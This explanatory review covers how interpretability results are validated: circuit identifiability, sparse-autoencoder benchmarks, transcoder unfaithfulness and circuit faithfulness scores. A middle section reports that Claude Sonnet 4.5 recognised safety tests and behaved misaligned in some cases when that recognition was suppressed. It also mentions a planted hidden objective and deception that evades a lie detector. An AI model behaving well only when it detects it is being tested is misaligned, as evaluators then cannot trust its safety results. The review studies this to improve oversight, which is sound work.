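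### Several mechanisms can pass the same test

All these criteria would be easier to interpret if only one explanation could satisfy them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether only one does, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the chosen criteria.

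They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both are. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in a network with six hidden neurons as if it were a separate network, and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed the ways of interpreting its neurons as logic gates that matched the activations. There were 536 on average, which gave more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

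They also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that might implement each one. A match was perfect only if every swap of activations had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The stricter causal test therefore reduced the number of explanations but didn't settle which algorithm the network used.

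Choosing the simplest explanation helps only partly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers select for both faithfulness and small size. In one of its examples, the two smallest explanations are mirror images, so simplicity is no reason to prefer either one.

The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations in the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. That gives some reason to hope that a language model, which learns many tasks, has fewer alternatives. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

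Researchers have also found alternative explanations in language models, although they cannot search an entire model exhaustively. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language model. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

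*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows what this could mean for an audit. Mahale analysed one task in GPT-2 small while varying seven choices, such as the type of ablation and the metric, using only options from published code. A fixed rule turned each of the 7,561 resulting circuits into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two sets of choices led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common to its late layers.

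Mahale's circuits also behaved differently from one another, unlike the interchangeable ones in the Pythia models. These results may be compatible, because Méloux and colleagues held the test fixed and found many explanations that passed it, whereas Mahale also varied the test, so some of Mahale's circuits may have been worse. But even with a single metric throughout, the statements differed in 59.4% of comparisons, so the test was not the only source of disagreement.

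A researcher who claims that a network implements an algorithm must also say how the network's activations correspond to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly if this correspondence can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, algorithms fitted even networks with random weights almost perfectly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the debate over which correspondences to allow, including whether they should be linear. InterpBench avoids much of this freedom because Gupta and colleagues assigned each part of the program to a component before training the network.

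### What "the" true endpoint then means

Researchers can define faithfulness more narrowly. Jacovi and Goldberg tied it to a particular model, task and region of inputs, and researchers can also specify the interventions and the level of detail. Several explanations can then be equally faithful, and a good metric should score them equally.

Researchers who score a method by its overlap with one circuit found by hand in an ordinary model may penalise it for finding another circuit that works just as well. Testing both circuits with the same interventions would be fairer. Overlap is a more reasonable measure on InterpBench, because training its models suppressed the influence of components outside the chosen circuit.

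Explanations that score equally well on one set of tests may score differently on another. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructed pairs of systems that a given experiment could not tell apart, and in every case another recording or intervention could. The paper also shows that some claims are much easier to support than others. Researchers can show that a sufficient circuit of at most ten components exists by finding one, but to show that no smaller circuit is sufficient, they have to rule out all the smaller ones. A metric validated on claims that a circuit is sufficient may therefore provide little evidence about claims that it is the smallest.

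Some researchers believe that a network implements one particular algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject this view, but points out that recovering the algorithm still requires evidence that singles it out. Other researchers don't think they need to recover it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes how someone could use an SAE's features to predict and control a model without claiming that the features are the model's own concepts, much as some philosophers accept a scientific theory for its predictions without believing in the unobservable things it describes.

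### Is practical success enough?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also puts usefulness first. It has given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and now judges its work by measurable results on proxy tasks, which are meant to track progress towards making future AI systems safe. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make researchers believe they had come closer to that goal.

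The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them, and researchers found designs that reproduced activations more closely with the same number of features. But the team could not say what a smaller error meant, or how small it had to be. It learned more from testing concrete predictions, such as its expectation that classifiers built on SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data. For the most part, they did not. In surrogate validation terms, the team had spent months improving a surrogate without checking whether anything else improved.

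Its main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted this direction, the model showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. They had derived the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

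Critics reply that researchers can succeed at such tasks without understanding the model. Subtracting a direction can change behaviour without anyone knowing why. Google DeepMind largely concedes this, and classes the Sonnet experiment as using a model's internals for control rather than for understanding. It also considers whether the direction contained concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but doubts that this happened.

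The hidden-objective game of Marks and colleagues is open to the same criticism, although it looks more like a test of understanding. Google DeepMind notes that a small share of the documents in the players' dataset openly described the planted behaviour, so some of the winning approaches amounted to an elaborate text search. As an example of over-optimising a proxy, it describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". This detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives more carefully.

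Methods for studying a model's internals take a lot of resources, and critics also worry that if these methods have to beat simple prompting on every task, researchers may drop work that teaches them something about the model but doesn't outperform prompting. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should work this way but thinks too many already do.

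Part of the disagreement is about what understanding means. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. By this definition, practical success is evidence of understanding only if it came from knowledge of the mechanisms. Researchers can check this by comparing their method with one that uses no such knowledge, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they gave the predictor only the conversation.

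Which side is right depends on what the metric is for. If a company wants to find hidden behaviours before releasing a model, detection is the true endpoint and faithfulness is itself a surrogate. A patient similarly cares about living longer, not about how the drug works. But companies most need interpretability when they have no other way to check the answer, for example when they want to know whether a model behaved well only because it silently recognised a test. They would have to rely on success in cases with known answers, but the tools that did well in auditing games did not help with the natural behaviours studied by Karvonen and colleagues.

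## Do scores for sparse autoencoders track the features that are really there?

Some scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do, at least on artificial data. When researchers plant known features in synthetic activations, a standard score called sparse probing ranks SAEs in roughly the right order. Another score, spurious correlation removal, ranks better SAEs higher or lower depending on a single setting. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but experiments on real models show that an SAE can do well on several standard scores even when half of it is random.

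### How a sparse autoencoder works

Language models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. At the layers these studies examine, Google's small model Gemma-2-2B has activations of 2,304 numbers, which would limit it to that many concepts per layer if each number represented one concept. It can represent far more if each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

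An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, whose entries are called latents and are mostly zero. Its decoder assigns each latent a direction and adds up the directions of the active latents to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic design, training adjusts the weights to minimise

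$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, and λ sets how heavily.

Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term refers to the model's true features. Researchers hope that the sparsest accurate reconstruction will use those features, but it may not. Since every pig is a mammal, text about pigs should activate both a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent. An SAE can instead learn "pig" and "mammal except pig", so that only one of the two activates on text about pigs. The reconstruction is sparser and just as accurate, but the latent that appears to represent "mammal" doesn't activate on pigs.

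### What the scores compute

The simplest scores measure reconstruction. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activations:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

Here H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the SAE's output, and H_0 is its loss when zeros replace the activations. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the score is 0.95. If H_0 were 18.0 instead, the same SAE would score 0.975 without being any better.

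Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight kinds of score and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. They consider good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. An infinitely wide SAE could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active latent, but explain nothing.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents capture a concept that researchers have chosen, such as whether a text is in French. The researchers pick the latents whose average values differ most between French and other texts, train a simple classifier on those latents alone, and report its accuracy.

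In automated interpretation, one language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions.

To measure spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a biased classifier to recognise a profession using texts in which, say, every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman, so it can succeed by detecting gender. They then ablate the N latents most associated with gender and measure how much its accuracy improves on balanced texts. If the biased classifier is 60% accurate, an unbiased one is 90% accurate and the ablation brings accuracy to 75%, SCR is 0.5.

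Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) also uses ablation. Researchers train one classifier for each of several professions and ablate the latents that matter most for one classifier. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the others.

SAEBench also includes RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents changes one fact without changing others. A successful edit might change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leave the language as French.

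Scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can disagree. Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first part of the list of latents must also work as an SAE by itself, reconstruct activations slightly worse than other designs but do much better on several other scores. On a real language model, nobody can check which of these scores ranks the designs correctly.

### A synthetic model with 16,384 known features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore built a program that generates artificial activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is a fixed, nearly random direction. To create an activation, the program chooses which features are active, scales each one's direction by a strength, and adds the results. On average, 34 features are active at once.

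The program imitates some of the structure of real concepts. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, just as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Features with the same parent are never active together, as no animal is both a dog and a bird. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together.

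Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit whatever remains unexplained, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction, so a researcher choosing between these two designs by reconstruction would have picked the one that recovered the features less well. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between feature directions, the matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations even better and recovered the features even worse, apparently because they were exploiting the overlap.

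This is close to an ideal case for SAEs, because the features really are directions that are added together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design that fails here is very unlikely to work on a real model. Success here is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how much they overlap.

### Which scores tracked the known features

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the synthetic model to check sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The test covered 35 SAEs, made up of five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Chanin measured their true quality in two ways:

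- Direction recovery pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages how closely their directions align, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical.
- Firing recovery measures how well each latent is active when its feature is active and inactive when it is not. It is the F1 score, which combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's activations that it catches.

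Chanin then built synthetic versions of each score's tasks. The sparse probing tasks were 92 yes-or-no questions, such as whether feature 1,347 was active. Some questions combined two or three features, because a human concept like "the letter L" might correspond to separate features for the uppercase and lowercase letter. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when a score puts the SAEs in the true order and −1 when it reverses it.

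| Score | Latents used or ablated | Correlation with direction recovery | Correlation with firing recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
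| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks the true features fairly well, though mainly their directions. Chanin leniently counts a score as successful if it tracks either measure. Sparse probing also doesn't separate good SAEs from very good ones well. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% on questions about single features, though their direction recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

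The correlation between SCR and SAE quality changes from positive to negative as researchers ablate more latents. If the scores followed a normal distribution, these correlations would mean that the better of two SAEs gets the higher SCR score about 73% of the time with 10 latents, but only about 27% of the time with 500. Perhaps ablating 500 latents removes a lot of useful information along with the unwanted concept, and removes more of that information when the SAE is good. Even with 10 latents, the standard setting, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

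With 10 latents, TPP barely correlated with direction recovery. As a control, Chanin ran TPP on rarer features that the SAEs had too few latents to learn. A good score should not correlate with SAE quality on those features, but TPP's correlation was stronger there than on the features the SAEs should have learned.

In clinical-trial terms, this experiment compares many treatments (the SAEs) in one population (the synthetic model). It gives evidence on whether a score can be used to choose between SAEs for this model, but not on whether a high-scoring latent is a real feature, which is a question of individual-level surrogacy. Full trial-level validation would repeat the comparison on many models.

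Chanin changed the synthetic model and trained five new SAEs on each version. SCR's correlation with direction recovery was +0.90 when the features' strengths varied more, and −0.10 when features were active more often. Chanin attributes this difference to the change of model, but with only five SAEs per version, it could plausibly be due to chance. The correlation for sparse probing on single features also varied across the versions, from 0.00 to +1.00. These results are a reason to doubt that either correlation would carry over to a large language model, but they are too imprecise to show how much it would change.

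This test could not include automated interpretation, because the synthetic features have no meaning for a language model to describe. It also could not include RAVEL, which needs a real language model whose facts researchers can edit. There is therefore no comparable evidence that either score tracks true features.

### A good score from half of an SAE

Chanin also tested the scores on a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B after shuffling its decoder, so that each latent had the wrong direction. The sparse probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretation score stayed at 0.790. Both use only the encoder's output, so they cannot detect a broken decoder. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290.

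This complicates the good result for sparse probing, which tracked how well the SAEs recovered directions even though it doesn't measure directions. The correlation presumably arose because ordinary training improves the encoder and decoder together. A new training method that improved only the encoder could raise the score without improving the directions, much as fluoride raised bone density without making bones stronger. Researchers who rely on sparse probing would be wise to add a score that depends on the decoder, such as RAVEL.

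### Noise and training

A score can also mislead because it is noisy. Chanin ran each score five times on the same Gemma-2-2B SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column below shows how much the scores of two SAEs, run once each, must differ for a researcher to be 95% confident that the difference is more than this noise. "Sae-probes" is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

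| Score | Average | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the difference needed to tell two SAEs apart is nearly as large as the score itself. Averaging several runs would help, but many comparisons between SAE designs involve small differences.

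Chanin next followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A good score should generally rise as an SAE learns, and sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL's main score did. TPP fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more latents ablated, and SCR fell for two of the four at its standard setting. This test relies on more training giving better features. That is likely but not certain late in training, when an SAE may improve its reconstruction without improving its features.

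Choosing between similar SAEs was harder still. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 scores and settings reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those were basic training statistics such as reconstruction error. The others were sae-probes with one or five latents and RAVEL's main score. With SCR at its standard setting, a different variant scored best for each starting point, which would happen 38% of the time if the best variant were picked at random.

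Different scores also agreed much less when the SAEs were similar. The average correlation between the scores' rankings was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. Reconstruction error gave the most consistent rankings, but the matching pursuit SAEs show that it can be consistently wrong.

### Do SAEs beat random ones?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the scores on real models by comparing ordinary SAEs with deliberately crippled ones. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active. In a third, the decoder's directions could move, but only within a limited angle of their random starting points. These are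 the results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretation scores were also nearly the same for the fully trained SAE (0.90) and the one with directions near their random start (0.88). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, and that current scores are therefore not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

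The word "match" is too strong, because in the paper's own significance tests across two models, the fully trained SAEs did better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20. Each test used only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the SAEs were equally good.

Chanin's shuffled decoder also explains part of the result. Sparse probing ignores the decoder, so an SAE with random decoder directions and a trained encoder should do well on it. The random encoder is a fairer test of sparse probing, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation.

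The SAE whose directions stay near their random start could still have learned a lot about the features, which weakens Korznikov and colleagues' result but doesn't remove it. They required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to it at the start, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31, the sparse probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the RAVEL score from 0.73 to 0.68.

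A completely untrained SAE scores much worse. Chanin made both the encoder and decoder random, adjusting only the threshold to keep the usual number of latents active, and scores fell on all six tests in the audit. Sparse probing, for example, dropped from 0.858 to 0.744. The scores are therefore useful for detecting an SAE that has learned nothing, but much less useful for telling whether a trained SAE has found the model's own features.

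Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 43%. SAEs with about the same reconstruction score can therefore recover very different shares of the features.

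Reconstruction does sometimes rank SAEs correctly. When Korznikov and colleagues tried the same four designs on SynthSAEBench with 20 active latents, the designs ranked in the same order by explained variance and by feature recovery. Matryoshka came last on both, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that it recovered features best. The two teams used different settings and measures of recovery, so the ranking of designs may depend on such choices.

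One reply to the random baselines is that an SAE may represent a concept with a group of latents rather than one. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by giving the classifier five latents, and the best crippled SAE in each setting still came within 3–8% of the fully trained one. They also point out that researchers usually label and edit latents one at a time, so an SAE whose latents worked only in groups would be poorly suited to its main uses.

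They present their findings as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three crippled versions alongside it as controls and report the gap for each score. This would expose any score that random components can do well on. Nobody has yet shown that a larger gap means better recovery of true features, but researchers could check that on synthetic models.

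### SAEs against simple methods

SAEs with good scores have also done worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. Chanin's review of the 2025 evidence reports that Kantamneni and colleagues found classifiers built on a few SAE latents did worse than logistic regression on the original activations. This held when training data were scarce, when labels contained errors and when the test data differed from the training data. Another team found on the AxBench benchmark that SAEs were worse at steering a model's behaviour than prompting or a direction calculated from the difference between two sets of examples. Simple methods also beat SAEs on several of SAEBench's own tasks.

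These results show that SAEs are often the wrong tool when researchers already know which concept they want, but they are weaker evidence about whether the features are real. In SynthSAEBench, logistic regression detected the known features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE, even though the features were exactly the kind that SAEs are designed to recover. Logistic regression had the advantage of labelled examples of each feature, which SAEs are trained without.

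Stability is more directly relevant to faithfulness. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting point and found that they shared just 30% or so of their features. If the model has one set of true features, at least one of the two SAEs must have missed many of them.

### The right output from the wrong computation

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain. To describe how the layer computes its output, researchers use a transcoder, a similar network that predicts the layer's output from its input. They can then study the transcoder in place of the layer, but it might produce the right output by a different method.

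Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one, using two units per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learns almost exactly this method. When Olah repeated one input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a latent that detected this input and produced the whole answer at once. The original model treats the input like any other, so the transcoder had memorised something the model had not.

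Memorising the input was useful because training rewards sparsity. The original method needs three active latents for this input, while memorising it needs only one. The transcoder's output is still correct and its explanation is sparser, so it would score better despite being less faithful, which is a small version of the surrogate paradox.

The difference appears when the input changes. Suppose the memorising latent adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and writes the result in all three positions. For the repeated input, it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If the first number falls to 0.5, the original model returns 0.5, 1, 1, but this latent gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. Other latents might correct the error, but anyone reading the explanation would wrongly conclude that the second and third outputs depend on the first input.

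Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference by penalising any mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original model's. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. With the penalty, the memorising latent disappeared, though some of the remaining latents were still slightly off. Olah warns that a transcoder might learn to satisfy the penalty without becoming faithful, and that a perfect match may not be desirable for real models with superposition. Olah presents the note as preliminary, and it shows that the problem can occur but doesn't establish how often.

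*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model that computes true-or-false functions. Cross-layer transcoders replaced a multi-step mechanism with a sum of single-step ones. Their explanation matched the model's behaviour but hid the order of the model's steps.

Guarantees about outputs do not solve this problem. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derived an upper limit on a language model's prediction loss from the performance of a version that runs on SAE reconstructions. The limit rises with that version's loss, the change in loss caused by reconstruction, and the chance that new text needs features missing from an earlier sample. For three models, including Llama-3-8B, the limits were informative only in the sense that they were better than guessing every word with equal probability.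 Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say their guarantee covers predictions, not whether individual features play a causal role.

A better check is to intervene on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats a diagram from a replacement network as a hypothesis until researchers have done this. They can alter a feature that the replacement network identified and see whether the original model's output changes as predicted. If the replacement network misrepresents the computation, some of those predictions should fail.

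Such checks work only for mechanisms that the replacement network contains. In their survey, Barez and colleagues discuss this as part of the "proxy fidelity problem". In their example, a safety team searches a replacement network for a deception circuit and finds none. The original model might still have one, but the team has no circuit to alter to find out. Barez and colleagues recommend training replacement networks to respond to swapped activations as the original does, much as Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench models. They also want theorists to work out how far two computations can differ when their outputs match closely. Until then, they advise teams to report only that they found no such circuit in the parts they searched.

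## Do circuit faithfulness scores favour the better circuit?

Faithfulness scores usually favour the better circuit when the other one is badly wrong, at least with a suitable type of ablation. They are less reliable for comparing pairs of circuits found by the same search method. In a 2026 study of four tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well got the higher score in 18% of such pairs.

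### How a circuit is scored

To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare the resulting output with that of the intact model. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Researchers can measure this behaviour by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", averaged over many such sentences. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give a common normalised formula:

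$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m(M) is the intact model's logit difference, m(C) is the difference with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) is the difference with everything ablated. If these are 4.0, 3.3 and 0.5, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, researchers ablate the circuit, keep the rest, and use the resulting logit difference in place of m(C), which gives a second score called completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Arora and colleagues used both scores to argue that about 200 neurons can account for subject-verb agreement in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and therefore that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of SAE features.

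A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) use a version of the faithfulness score that divides the circuit's change in behaviour between two paired prompts by the full model's change. If the model's behaviour changes by only 0.02 and the circuit's by 0.10, the score is 5, although the two changes differ by 0.08. Wu and colleagues attribute extremely poor scores on single prompts to this effect, not to defects in the circuits.

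Another score compares the probabilities of all possible next words. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, mainly use the negative of the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

$$F(C) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p_M(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_M(y \mid x)}{p_C(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The best possible score is 0. If the intact model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and the circuit gives them 80% and 20%, the score for that prompt is −0.037.

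Both formulas depend on what replaces the ablated signals. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation replaces them with zeros, which the rest of the network may never normally receive.
- Mean ablation replaces them with their average over many prompts. An average over prompts for the same task still carries whatever those prompts have in common.
- Resampling replaces them with the activations from another prompt. These are realistic one at a time, but they may not fit the prompt that the circuit is processing.

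Some researchers keep every outgoing connection from any component that supplies the circuit, while others keep only the connections the search selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the first, more lenient option raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Comparing circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues tested whether the circuit with the higher score is also the one that better reproduces the model's behaviour. They used ten of the InterpBench models, which Gupta and colleagues had trained to follow known programs, and four tasks in ordinary pretrained models. The tasks were choosing the right name, choosing a later year (Greater-Than), completing the documentation of a Python function, and completing an acronym. The two circuits in each pair were the same size, since a larger circuit would have an unfair advantage.

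They judged behaviour on 100 prompts not used for scoring. They ran each circuit on every prompt three times, each time resampling everything outside the circuit from a different prompt, and counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, even when the model was wrong. On Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the circuit chose a later year. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better behaviour on these prompts has the lower faithfulness score.

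The first experiment randomly swapped parts of each task's known or published circuit for parts outside it. The swaps ranged from a single part to three-quarters of the circuit. It used no search method, so any misranking came from the score itself. The table gives the share of pairs of edited circuits that the KL score misranked.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
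| Choosing a name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| InterpBench, range over ten tasks | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

On Greater-Than, changing only the replacement values from resampled activations to zeros made the score worse than chance at identifying the better circuit. In the misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit was correct 25.5 percentage points less often than the other circuit, on average.

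The second experiment used circuits from four search methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and checks the effect on the output. EAP estimates those effects from gradients, EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task and compared circuits from the same method. On the pretrained models, the KL score under resampling misranked 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Scores based on logit or probability differences did about as badly, misranking 16.4% and 17.6% of all pairs.

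### Misranking as sign agreement

Subtracting the misranking rate from 100% overstates sign agreement, because Geng and colleagues counted ties as not misranked, and a tie is not a correct ranking either. In the second experiment, the two circuits had the same held-out behaviour in 15.5% of the pairs from pretrained models. The figures below are calculated from the published counts and leave out the few pairs with tied scores.

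| Ablation | Misranked | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, pairs without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 18.0% | 66% | 79% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 57% | 67% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 43% | 51% |

Chance agreement on untied pairs is 50%, because both circuits come from the same method and neither is the newer one. The score was therefore useful for identifying the better circuit under resampling, with about the agreement that a trial-level R² of 0.6 would give if effects were normally distributed. It was useless for this under zero ablation. These estimates are less precise than 5,316 independent pairs would give, because the pairs share circuits (30 circuits make 435 pairs) and all come from four tasks.

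Ties also explain part of the difference between the two groups of models. The misranking rate under resampling was 8.7% on InterpBench, but 38% of the circuit pairs there were tied, often because both circuits matched the model perfectly. Among the untied pairs the rate was 14%, compared with 21% for the pretrained models.

Most errors under resampling were small. The median loss in held-out behaviour was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost five points or more. With 100 prompts and three runs each, 0.67 points is a difference of two answers in 300. A new set of prompts could easily reverse such a difference, so some of the misrankings are probably due to noise in the held-out measurement. Large errors were more common under zero ablation, where 506 of the 2,192 misranked pairs lost at least five points.

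### Does ablation itself cause the errors?

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Ablation changes the signals that a circuit's parts receive from outside it, so the circuit runs under conditions that do not occur in the intact model. One circuit may perform better than another under those conditions without describing the mechanism better.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment. In each pair, the held-out difference was at least half a point, and the score favoured the worse circuit on both the scoring prompts and the held-out ones. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections, leaving both circuits unchanged, and tried up to 50 selections of connections per pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection put the better circuit ahead on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about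 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically the ones leading into a single component.

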